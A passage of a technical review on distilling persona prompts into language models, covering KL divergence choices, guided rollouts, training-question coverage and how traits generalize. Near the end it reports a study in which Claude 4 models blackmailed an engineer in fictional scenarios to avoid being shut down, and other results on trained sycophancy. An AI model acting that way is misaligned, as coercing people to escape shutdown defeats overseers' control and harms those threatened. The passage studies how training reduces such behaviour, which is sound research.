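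Part of the gap probably comes from how Ye and colleagues chose the results. They saved a version of the student every two training steps and reported the average of its three highest test accuracies. This favours the trained students over the unprompted and prompted models, which had only one version each.

For other kinds of prompts, Ye and colleagues suggest that student models can beat the prompted model because they have practised on training questions it never saw. The students trained on the medical prompt cannot have learned facts from it, because it only tells the model to use established knowledge, weigh the options and explain its choice.

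Training on the student's own answers may raise scores simply by making the model more decisive. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, ran on-policy distillation on competition mathematics with different prompts for the teacher. Giving the teacher a correct solution to each problem raised the student's accuracy by 10.6 points. Telling it to answer as quickly as possible raised accuracy by 17.5 points, and telling it to commit to one approach raised it by 16.9. Telling it to question every step added only 1.7. The two most effective instructions also reduced the entropy of the teacher's output the most. Even wrong solutions, or solutions to other problems, produced substantial gains. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned what the prompt contains.

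Answer format may also help explain the smaller Llama's safety results. Without a prompt, it scored 30.7 percent on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing if the two answers were about equally common. Many of its answers probably failed for reasons other than bad judgement, such as a refusal to judge or a missing answer tag. The safety prompt specifies the answer format, and training may have taught the model that format more reliably than the prompt did.

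Students elsewhere have also outscored their teachers. In *UniSD* (2026), a distilled student averaged 73.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 69.0 for the best way of prompting the original model. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports the same pattern in image classifiers. Students with enough capacity to match their teachers still made very different predictions, and when teacher and student had the same design, the mismatch came with better accuracy on new images. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between students' performance and their agreement with their teachers.

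A persona has no correct answers to learn, so a student that scores higher than its teacher has usually exaggerated a trait. Dhoot and colleagues distilled their risk-averse constitutions with on-policy text and the reverse KL. On the standard test, a menu of gambles with stated odds, the Gemma students roughly matched their prompted teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less and fell short of theirs. In other formats, such as odds given in words, the best students from the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, more often than their own teachers.

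Going beyond the prompt was not always an improvement. The constitutions specify a degree of caution and reject timidity, but the larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question that tested exactly when a gamble becomes worth taking. It would have scored highly on a measure that only counted cautious choices.

A student's accuracy without the prompt also doesn't show how it will behave with the prompt. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that putting the original prompt back often made a distilled student less accurate on the same medical and safety tasks.

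### Faster progress from the teacher's text

Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, although they distilled documents instead of personas. They used the forward KL and a frozen teacher for both kinds of training, so only the source of the text differed. On questions about recent Wikipedia articles, the off-policy student needed about a fifth as many training tokens as the on-policy student to reach 78 percent accuracy, but it then levelled off and the on-policy student finished higher. On chemistry questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 34.2 percent to 65.3 percent with off-policy training and to 71.0 percent with on-policy training.

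Off-policy training is faster because the teacher's text gives the student more to correct. In one example, the student has to describe a company's marketing team. The teacher, which has a company memo in its input, starts to describe the team's leadership, while the student writes something generic. Once the student has started a generic sentence, the memo has little effect on how it should continue, so the teacher's predictions mostly match the student's. On the chemistry task, the average divergence in the first quarter of an on-policy answer was 3.3 times that in the last quarter. The text after an early mistake is also less useful to learn from, because a student that has corrected the mistake will rarely produce that text again.

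Speculative self-distillation mixes the two sources within a single answer. At each position, the teacher generates the next token if the two models' next-token probabilities diverge by more than a threshold. Otherwise the student does. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities at every position, whichever model generated the token. On the task about a company memo, the teacher generated up to 43 percent of the tokens early in training and 1 to 5 percent by the end, so training became mostly on-policy without a preset schedule.

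Across three tasks, the mixed method used 38 to 69 percent fewer training tokens than on-policy training, and its final accuracy was within 1.4 points of on-policy training's. On the chemistry task, it took about 130 minutes to reach the accuracy that on-policy training reached in 414, though this relied on modified software and a second processor for the teacher. It also preserved other abilities best. After the Qwen model was trained on chemistry, its average score on six general tests fell by 1.4 points with the mixed method, 4.5 with on-policy training and 6.6 with off-policy training.

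The signal may fade less for a persona than for a memo. A memo is relevant to a few facts, whereas Marlow's plain manner applies to every sentence, so the prompted teacher's predictions may still differ from a gushing student's halfway through an answer. But a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, and enough gushing could outweigh the persona description. A developer can check by plotting the divergence between teacher and student against the position in the answer.

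### Repeated rounds of distillation

In June 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of on-policy training can reverse when distillation is repeated. Their paper, *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, studied AI agents that search the web. In each round, the agent attempted a set of tasks, and a stronger model summarised the attempts as written advice. The agent with this advice in its input became the teacher, and the student learned to work without the advice. The trained student then became the agent for the next round.

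The table gives the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent on one benchmark, WebWalkerQA. Before any training it scored 16.6 percent.

| Advice in the teacher's input | Training text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected afresh at each step | Student's | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Selected afresh at each step | Teacher's | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| The same throughout the task | Student's | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
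| The same throughout the task | Teacher's | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |

When the advice changed from step to step, on-policy training beat off-policy training by 4.4 points after the first round but trailed it by 1.6 after the third. Chen and colleagues explain that a teacher commenting on the student's attempt can only make local corrections to a search that may already be going wrong. When the teacher does the whole task, the student trains on a complete example of how the advice shapes a search. On-policy training also came to require much more compute, because the student's attempts grew from an average of 2.5 turns to 21.9 after one weight update.

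Chen and colleagues kept only the teacher's successful attempts for off-policy training. On-policy training had no such filter, so the comparison partly measures the value of discarding failures. The two methods also used different directions of KL divergence, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

A persona prompt usually stays the same for a whole conversation, so the lower half of the table is the closer parallel. There, off-policy training fluctuated and finished 7.1 points behind on-policy training, and both methods ended far below their best scores. Agents given fixed advice often learned to answer before searching, a failure specific to this kind of task. But a developer who revises a persona every month and distils each version into the previous student would also be training in repeated rounds. Distilling each version into the original model instead would avoid the accumulated damage.

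### On-policy training for fictional characters

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct test on personas. Their method, OSPD, trains a Qwen model to play literary characters from a short summary. The student holds conversations of up to 40 turns with another model, which sometimes asks questions designed to probe the character. The teacher reads the student's replies with the full character profile in its input. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, a compromise between a frozen teacher and one that changes at every step.

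OSPD also switches between the two directions of KL from token to token. At position $k$, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha_k)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher}) + \alpha_k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

where $\alpha_k$ is close to 0 when the teacher's entropy is well below average and close to 1 when it is well above. Where the profile all but dictates the next word, as in a catchphrase or a fact about the character's past, the reverse KL pushes the student to get it right. Where many words would do, the forward KL keeps the student's language varied. In role-play, 38 percent of tokens fell clearly into the first group and 42 percent into the second. In mathematics, 81 percent fell into the first.

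The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 5 on CharacterBench, a test of role-play.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.51 |
| Off-policy text instead of the student's own | 3.29 |
| Forward KL only | 3.37 |
| Reverse KL only | 3.38 |

Replacing the student's own text lowered the score more than any other change tested, including changing the direction of the KL. In a separate comparison, OSPD also beat a student trained off-policy with a teacher ten times as large, which scored 3.27. As conversations went from 10 to 60 turns, consistency with the character fell by 5.2 points out of 100 for OSPD and by 16.5 for that student. OSPD's slower decline fits the exposure-bias argument, since out-of-character replies can compound over a long conversation, but the two students also had different teachers, which may explain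 some of the gap.

Xu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 0.01 difference between the two fixed directions is not meaningful, and the larger gaps need replication. OSPD is also not purely on-policy, because its loss includes ordinary fine-tuning on existing character dialogues. Without that part, the score fell to 3.38. A judge model also discards conversations in which the student strays badly out of character, because the teacher's probabilities may be unreliable on them. Removing this filter lowered the score only to 3.47, so bad conversations did limited harm in this experiment.

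## Traits the unprompted model almost never shows

On-policy training can only correct text that the student writes, so it can fail when a persona includes something the student almost never writes. Training can make Marlow's plain speech more common because an unprompted model sometimes speaks plainly. But without the prompt, a model asked for its name will almost never answer "Marlow".

Suppose the unprompted model gives that name in one answer in a million, and training runs for 100 steps with 128 questions each. The expected number of answers containing the name is

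$$12{,}800 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.013$$

Nearly 99 runs in 100 would never produce it at all.

In the form of on-policy training that uses the least compute, the teacher gives a probability only for the token the student wrote. If the student writes "I am an AI assistant", training can make "an" less likely, but the freed probability goes mostly to other words the student was already likely to write, and nothing directs it to the persona's name, "Marlow".

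If the student did write "Marlow", the update would be large. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, derive it for one common loss of this kind. The logit of the sampled token changes by

$$(\ln p_v - \ln q_v)(1 - q_v)$$

times the learning rate, where $p_v$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $q_v$ is the student's. If the teacher gives "Marlow" 0.9 and the student gives it 0.000001, the change is 13.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sampled word never changes that word's logit by more than 1 in the same units. The signal for a rare name is strong, but it almost never arrives.

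### Why scoring every token does not fully help

If the loss compares the two models' full distributions, it includes the teacher's higher probability for "Marlow" after "I am", whichever word the student wrote next. Ye and colleagues compare only the student's 256 most likely tokens, so a rare enough name could still be left out. With the reverse KL, however, the update is tiny even when the name is included.

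To see why, let $z_v$ be the student's logit for token $v$. Raising one logit changes every token's probability:

$$\frac{\partial q_u}{\partial z_v} = q_u\big(\mathbb{1}[u=v] - q_v\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Applying this to each divergence gives the two gradients used earlier for the pirate:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = q_v\left(\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\right)$$

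$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = q_v - p_v$$

The first line is the reverse KL. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) points out that its gradient goes to zero as $q_v$ does, however high the teacher's probability for the token. The forward-KL gradient goes to $-p_v$, so a token with high probability under the teacher gets a strong push even if its probability under the student is close to zero.

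Suppose only "Marlow" or "an" can follow "I am". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives "Marlow" a probability of one in a million. The table is calculated with a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits.

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence before training | 2.3 | 12.1 |
| First change in the logit for "Marlow" | +0.000016 | +0.9 |
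| Steps until "Marlow" is the likelier word | about 33,000 | 8 |

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove a general version of this gap. Training time grows at most logarithmically in $1/q_v$ under the forward KL, but at least as fast as a power of $1/q_v$, up to a logarithmic factor, under the reverse KL. However, the exponent shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With 100,000 tokens, the power is roughly the 12.5th root, which is only about 3 when $1/q_v$ is a million. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a real language model, and their experiment is better evidence.

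Researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student, to complete Python programs with functions from 96 programming interfaces released after the model. On prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the correct function name a probability of at most 0.001, training with the forward KL quickly raised its success rate to the teacher's. Training with the reverse KL was much slower, even though the loss was computed over the full vocabulary. An equal mixture of the two losses did about as well as the forward KL alone.

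The reverse KL did as well or better in mathematics, where the student could already solve some of the problems. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) found a similar difference using invented lookup tables. After on-policy training with the reverse KL, students were 79 percent accurate at combining tables they already knew in new ways, but 13 percent accurate on tables that only the teacher knew. Switching to the forward KL taught them much of the knowledge they had missed.

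A plain or cautious manner mostly rearranges things the model can already say, which may be why Dhoot and colleagues could teach risk aversion to their Gemma models with the reverse KL. A name, a catchphrase or an invented past is closer to a new lookup table that the model has to memorize. The reverse KL looks like the wrong choice for teaching an unknown name. OSPD relies mainly on it for such words, but its student kept a summary containing the character's name, so it never had to learn one.

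### Changing the text or changing the loss

A developer could also deal with rare traits by training on the teacher's text, where the name appears often. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) varied the text and the loss separately while distilling biomedical articles into Llama-3.1-8B. Their scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right answer is nearer the top of a list.

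| Training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student's | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher's | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Changing the text had little effect compared with changing the loss. Under the reverse KL, even text full of the right answers did not help, because the gradient on each unfamiliar token was still close to zero.

Whether a student trains on its own text or on correct text matters more when the thing to be learned is long. Cho and colleagues had a model memorise random codes from a document. If the code is ABCD and the student's own answer starts with X, it gets no practice at continuing from A, AB or ABC, so it has to learn A before it can be trained on B. With the forward KL and the student's own text, recall collapsed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while training on the correct codes worked at nearly every length. Hao and colleagues trained students on-policy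 on invented facts, and the students likewise learned 4-token answers first and 32-token answers last. A two-word name should therefore cause little delay, but a fixed fifty-word disclaimer might cause more.

The teacher can also correct a name only early on, as with the company memo. In *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a prompt telling the teacher to withhold certain facts sharply lowered the probability of the first token in a revealing answer but had little effect on later ones. Similarly, once a student has written "I am an AI", a teacher prompted as Marlow will mostly predict "assistant" next.

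### Teaching a model the name EdgeRunner AI

In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on an actual persona prompt. The one-paragraph prompt tells the model that it is EdgeRunner AI, names the team that designed it, gives its purpose as military intelligence and helpful answers, and instructs it always to use that name when asked who it is. The teacher and student were both Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model from Nvidia, and training lasted 100 steps. The teacher scored only the tokens that appeared in each answer, so the student could not learn a name that never appeared.

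Ordinary on-policy training failed completely. Without the prompt, no saved version of the student ever called itself EdgeRunner AI.

To remedy this, half of the training answers were guided rollouts, which the student's current weights generated with the persona prompt in the input. The training code then removed the prompt and scored the same text as if the student had written it unaided. If a tenth of 12,800 training questions asked for a name and the prompted model always gave the new one, guided rollouts would produce 640 examples of it, while ordinary training would probably produce almost none.

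Guiding some of the answers makes the training partly off-policy. A standard correction would reweight those answers by how likely the unprompted student was to write them, but Lazaridis and colleagues left it out because it would reduce the influence of the rare tokens they wanted the student to learn. Guiding an eighth of the answers was enough for the student to learn the name. Guiding all of them lowered mathematics scores without improving naming.

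### The evidence mask

A persona prompt also changes the teacher in ways the developer may not want to copy. To limit this, Lazaridis and colleagues ran the teacher twice over each answer, with and without the prompt $C$, and calculated the "evidence" for each token $y_t$:

$$e_t = \log p_0(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}) - \log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token has positive evidence if the prompt makes it more likely. The mask drops all other tokens from the loss. In "I am EdgeRunner AI", the name has very high evidence, while "am" has almost none because the model would have written it without the prompt.

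The researchers also tried a softer version, which keeps every token but gives more weight to those with higher evidence. Some runs included an anchor, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The table gives each student's best score across all its saved versions. "System" means the persona prompt was a system message, and "user" means it came at the start of the user's message.

| Training | Names itself, identity probe | Names itself, persona probe | AIME25 |
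|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Unguided | 0 | 0 | 0.517 |
| Unguided, soft weights | 0 | 0 | 0.550 |
| Guided, system | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.583 |
| Guided, user | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.544 |
| Guided, soft weights | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.569 |
| Guided, mask, system | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.575 |
| Guided, mask, user | 0.542 | 0.521 | 0.550 |
| Guided, mask and anchor, system | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
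| Guided, mask and anchor, user | 0.562 | 0.583 | 0.556 |

The identity probe has 12 questions such as "Who are you?" The persona probe adds 12 ordinary requests, such as a multiplication, to see whether the identity appears elsewhere. But according to a figure caption, the persona rates cover only the identity questions, which would explain why the two columns are so similar. If so, the persona rates do not show how the model behaves when nobody asks who it is.

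Guidance clearly caused the increase from zero to more than half. The table provides no evidence that the mask helped, since the highest naming rates came from a run without it. All the rates are multiples of 1/48, so each is probably based on about 48 answers, with a standard error of around seven percentage points. Choosing the best saved version also inflates the rates.

Lazaridis and colleagues give a different reason for using the mask, which is that it shows where the persona signal is. They trained three guided students with the anchor, each on a different group of tokens, and compared them after 100 steps.

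| Tokens used in training | Gives the new name | Gives an old or generic name | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt makes them more likely | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.556 |
| Prompt makes them less likely | 0 | 0.583 | 0.517 |
| Prompt barely changes them | 0 | 0.708 | 0.508 |

The model learned the name only from the tokens with positive evidence. This is almost inevitable, because the prompt makes the name far more likely, so the other two groups exclude it. The result also doesn't show precisely which tokens were responsible, because the positive mask still kept about two-thirds of all tokens by the end of training, many more than a name could account for. A stricter threshold might show whether the name alone is enough, but the researchers report results only for a threshold of zero.

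The mask can also select the wrong tokens. When the teacher's input contained a worked solution to a mathematics problem instead of a persona, training on positive evidence lowered the AIME25 score from 0.531 to 0.392 at best. Lazaridis and colleagues think the mask selected tokens that revealed the answer to that particular problem. A persona prompt made of example conversations might cause similar trouble if the teacher reuses their content.

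### How much the result supports

Lazaridis and colleagues used AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, to check that learning the name had not damaged the model. The guided students' best scores ranged from 0.533 to 0.583, all at least as high as the original model's. The researchers caution that the differences between guided methods are small compared with sampling variation, so the table does not rank them. The best naming score and the best mathematics score in a row can come from different saved versions of the student.

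A direct comparison suggests that the anchor helps preserve mathematical performance but reduces naming. With the prompt as a system message, removing the anchor lowered the AIME25 score from 0.533 to 0.467 and raised the naming rate from 0.396 to 0.542. Several of the experiments used a single training run, so these differences may not replicate.

Even the best student named itself in only about two-thirds of its answers to direct questions, although the prompt requires it every time. The paper gives no rate for the prompted model. If that model always named itself, the naming rates would also be recovery scores, since the baseline is zero, and guided training would have kept between half and about 70 percent of the prompt's effect. The scorer matches fixed patterns such as "I am EdgeRunner", so it may miss a correct answer phrased unusually. The experiment covers only one model and one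 name, and a name is easier to detect than an unusual attitude or sense of humour.

### Letting the teacher write only a few words

Guided rollouts hand over whole answers to the prompted model, though the student may need help with only one word. Speculative self-distillation, from Talaei and colleagues, limits the teacher to such words, and Cho and colleagues use a gradual version. At each position they calculate

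$$g = 1 - e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

where $\kappa$ is the forward KL between teacher and student and $\tau$ is a constant. The next token comes from the teacher with probability $g$ and from the student otherwise. The same $g$ sets the weight of the forward KL in the loss, and the reverse KL gets the rest.

For a student learning to be Marlow, $g$ would be close to 1 after "I am" and close to 0 for most of the answer. On the biomedical questions, this method scored 0.486, compared with 0.324 for on-policy training with the reverse KL. With a larger $\tau$, the teacher supplied only about 6 percent of the sampling probability, and the method still scored 0.469. Neither group tried its method on a persona.

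## Which questions the training data must cover

A student can learn a trait, such as Marlow's name, only if some training question leads the teacher to show it. The training loss is an average over the training questions, so it doesn't measure how the student answers any others. A student could match the teacher perfectly in training and still answer all other questions as the original model would. The teacher doesn't have this problem because the persona prompt is always in its input. In practice, students do carry traits over to new questions, but the loss does not determine how far.

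Developers want the questions to serve three goals. Marlow should decline to flatter a novelist who is fishing for praise, so some questions have to invite flattery. The training should not make the model worse at arithmetic, so the data may need ordinary tasks on which the student learns to keep its original behavior. Marlow's plainness should also carry over to situations the questions don't cover, such as drafting an email with a software tool. The last two goals can conflict, since training that spreads a trait widely may also spread it to situations where the developer doesn't want it.

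### Learning the wrong cue

In an experiment by Snell and colleagues, the choice of inputs determined what the student learned. They took four classification tasks, including one on tweets and one on short stories, and gave each a number such as "[0]". The teacher saw the full instructions for a task. The student saw only the number and the text to classify, so it had to learn which instructions each number stood for. The researchers then shuffled the numbers and distilled again to check that new assignments could replace old ones.

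In one version of the data, each number appeared only with texts from its own task. The student could therefore ignore the numbers, because a tweet always came with the tweet task. In the mixed version, every number appeared with texts from all four tasks, so the student could identify the task only from the number.

To tell the two kinds of learning apart, Snell and colleagues also gave the students texts with the wrong number. A student that follows the numbers should do badly at the text's usual task, because the number corresponds to a different task.

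| Model | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 81 | – |
| Student before distillation | 49 | 48 |
| Student, separate texts | 68 | 61 |
| Student, mixed texts | 70 | 16 |

With the right number, the two trained students are only two points apart, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The student trained on separate texts had learned the tasks, but it mostly chose between them based on the kind of text. The shuffling did not cause this, because the wrong-number scores already averaged 59 and 15 after the first round, before any numbers had changed. Mixing the texts worked better on some tasks than on others. The final wrong-number score was zero on two tasks and 44 on the one about story titles.

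A persona trained only on chat has the same weakness. If every training question is a chat message, the student can reach a low loss by being plain-spoken only in chats, and may return to its old manner when it edits a spreadsheet. If every question is about the persona itself, the student may learn to describe a librarian who never flatters but still congratulate the novelist. The same remedy applies when a developer wants one model to play Marlow under one short label and a cheerful tutor under another. The developer should train both characters on the same questions, so that the prompts differ only in the label.

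### Generating questions from a persona description

Someone who has just written a persona description usually has no questions to go with it. Choi and colleagues trained a model to write the questions. Their persona conversations came from PERSONA-CHAT, a set of 10,907 dialogues in which five sentences describe each character.

The researchers first train a generator on the existing conversations to write lines that someone might say to a given persona. They then freeze the generator and give it a new persona. The lines it writes become the training questions for up to 80 steps of logit matching. The generator samples its words at random to keep the lines varied.

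For comparison, Choi and colleagues trained their model, the 220-million-parameter T5, on the description itself. They hid 15 percent of the description's tokens and had the model fill them in, the same task used to pretrain T5. In a second version, they gradually raised the hidden share to as much as 70 percent. They measured each version's perplexity (lower is better) on 100 conversations.

| Method | Perplexity | Recovery score |
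|---|---|---|
| No persona | 11.01 | 0 |
| Training on the description | 10.85 | 0.073 |
| Training on the description, with more hidden over time | 10.61 | 0.183 |
| Distillation on generated lines | 9.82 | 0.546 |
| Persona in the input | 8.83 | 1 |

Distillation recovered three times as much of the persona's effect as the better of the two alternatives. But training on the description uses neither conversations nor a teacher, so the comparison changes two things at once and does not show how much of the gain came from the questions.

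The results on other tasks are better evidence about question quality. On the pronoun task, where inputs are short, distillation recovered nearly all of the prompt's effect, while training on the instructions recovered only about half. Training on the instructions did better on two tasks with more complicated inputs: the logical inference task and picking the more likely cause or effect of an event. On the latter, its recovery score was 0.658, compared with 0.274 for distillation. Choi and colleagues attribute this to poor generated inputs, which is plausible, but the scores on those two tasks are unstable because the instructions helped so little.

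The persona result is also close to a best case for coverage, because the generator was trained on real PERSONA-CHAT conversations and its lines probably resembled the test conversations. The test could not show whether the model would have stayed in character when asked for a poem. In a final demonstration, Choi and colleagues distilled a 13,000-token Wikipedia article about Elon Musk into a larger T5 by splitting the article into pieces and training on each in turn. They published one conversation with the resulting model and describe it as cherry-picked, so it shows that the method can work on a long description, but not how reliably it does.

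Current models can write the questions without a specially trained generator. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) used a large language model to generate 1,000 plausible user inputs from each prompt.

### Sources of questions

Generic text is the easiest source to obtain. Anthropic's 2021 data and the SQuAD questions that Bhargava and colleagues used were both generic. Such text suits an instruction such as "always be sad", because an answer on any subject can be sad. It suits a conditional trait much less well. If one generic question in 500 invites flattery, a set of 4,096 contains about eight, and a student model could answer all eight wrongly with little effect on its average loss.

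Questions written for each trait fix that shortage. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) added such questions to a general set in *Open Character Training* and report that they needed far fewer examples as a result. However, the student may learn too broad a cue. If every training question about a manuscript is a plea for praise, the student may come to answer any question about manuscripts bluntly, even one about margins. Including near misses, such as the question about margins, should help for the same reason that mixed texts helped Snell and colleagues.

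Logs of real chats reflect how often users make each kind of request, so the student gets the most training on the most common ones. But logs too contain few rare situations, and they work badly beyond the first message because the user's second message responds to what a different assistant said. If the student has told the novelist "probably not", a follow-up that begins "Thanks, I'm so glad you liked it!" makes no sense.

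Longer conversations therefore need a partner that reacts to what the model says. *Generative Prompt Internalization* has one model play both sides by swapping the roles in its prompt. Xu and colleagues used a separate model as the partner for their literary characters. About 70 percent of what the partner said was natural conversation, and 30 percent was probing questions written from the full character profile. This mixture guards against both failures described above, because a model trained only on probing questions would learn to play the character only when questioned about it, while small talk alone might never touch on the character's past.

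### Leaving other tasks alone

Training on a wide range of questions causes a problem when the persona prompt makes the teacher worse at some of them, because a student that copies the teacher faithfully picks up the harm along with the benefit. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured both effects in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, using prompts that tell a model it is an expert in some field. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with the shortest descriptions and 66.3 percent with the longest. But a persona called "Safety Monitor" raised the share of attacks the model refused on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

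They distil only where the persona helps. The model writes questions that should suit each of 12 personas and answers each question with and without the persona description. It then compares the two answers in both orders, and the training set includes only the questions on which the persona improved the answer. Training produces a LoRA adapter with a gate, a small component that chooses for each question between the adapter and the original model, whose answers are unaffected by the distillation. The design suits an expert who is useful in one field, but it fits Marlow poorly because Marlow's manner should colour every answer, so there would be little reason to switch to the original model.

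Without a gate, a developer can put the same aim into the loss. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be questions where the persona should show and $\mathcal{U}$ be unrelated ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{R}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{U}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

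In the second term, the teacher answers without the prompt, so the student learns to keep its original behavior. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The developer deliberately gives up matching the prompted teacher on questions from $\mathcal{U}$.

Mixing in ordinary training examples is a cruder way to do the same thing. When Snell and colleagues taught addition to an 11-billion-parameter model, they combined 10,000 distillation examples with 65,536 examples of other language tasks. The model's score on those other tasks went from 57 to 58, with no measurable forgetting. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) distilled a constitution on questions to which one of its rules applied, and added mathematics and programming problems.

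Such precautions may not always be necessary. Bhargava and colleagues distilled prompts containing worked examples for six benchmarks and tested each student on the other benchmarks too. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent. But those prompts taught ways of solving problems, and a persona that changes how the model talks could do more or less harm.

### Carrying a trait to unfamiliar situations

A few experiments from 2026 varied the training situations while keeping the desired character roughly the same. The closest to context distillation is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where the model was an agent with email access and faced being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in coverage, since nearly all the training in good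 conduct had consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with.

The team tried to close the gap with several datasets and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three such scenarios. Before this training, the rate was 22 percent. Training on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the test, with answers in which the model behaved well, lowered it only to 15 percent. The team then generated the answers with a system prompt describing an agent that opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people, and removed the prompt before training. This form of context distillation, which uses sampled text, cut the rate to about 3 percent, or about 1 percent with 85 million tokens of data.

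A very different set of questions did as well with 3 million tokens. In these chats, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model has no tools and nothing at stake. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, on which the model trained on test-like dilemmas had improved less.

The advice and dilemma data differed in their answers as well as their questions. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. The rate was 19 percent without that step. Skipping a similar revision of the questions raised the rate only to 2 percent, a rise within the margin of error. The advice data shows that a character can carry over from conversation to action when the answers are good enough, but the comparison doesn't establish whether advice questions are better than dilemmas.

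In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to existing chat tasks during reinforcement learning and made the system prompts more varied, without changing the users' messages. The tools were never useful for the tasks, but the models still improved somewhat faster on the blackmail scenarios and similar ones. A developer could make the same change to a set of persona questions with almost no effort.

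How far a trait spreads also depends on the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers that showed one trait on one topic, then measured the trait on other topics. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers showing the trait on the training topic and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share on another topic, the results fell close to a line:

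$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50 percent at 0 and 97.7 percent at 2. For example, if $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ (invented values), a trait present in 97.7 percent of answers on the training topic would appear in 50 percent of answers on the other topic, and a trait present in 50 percent would appear in 16 percent.

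For sycophancy, the line was close to $p_{\text{out}} = p_{\text{in}}$. Models trained to flatter people who asked about law did so about as often when people asked about finance or sport. Unsafe advice spread less. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope $\beta$ was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter or the strength of regularisation barely changed the slopes. Restricting training to the last three layers lowered them for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy.

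These models learned from fixed datasets, not from a prompted teacher, and both traits were faults. If the pattern holds for distilled personas, a manner of speaking such as Marlow's may need training data on only a few topics, while a trait that depends on judging the subject needs many. A developer could roughly forecast the rest of the run by measuring the trait on one or two unfamiliar topics early in training.

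The system prompt used in training also affects how widely a behaviour spreads to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts in two models. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to most other prompts, while one learned under a more unusual character tended to stay limited to that character. The further the training prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state, the narrower the spread, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. A persona student normally trains with no system prompt, which should favour a wide spread. If a developer leaves a short, distinctive prompt in the student's template, the trait may depend on that prompt.

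Dhoot and colleagues kept the format of their main test, a menu of two options with stated odds, out of the training questions. Their 960 training situations covered 16 areas of life, including personal finance and charity, in six forms such as a request for advice or a third-person story. For comparison, they trained other models directly on such menus. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by placing the choice inside a longer piece of work, the menu-trained Qwen models made the intended choice only 46 to 57 percent of the time, far less often than the best distilled students. With no menu to choose from, menu-trained models often filled in the answer template from their training and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

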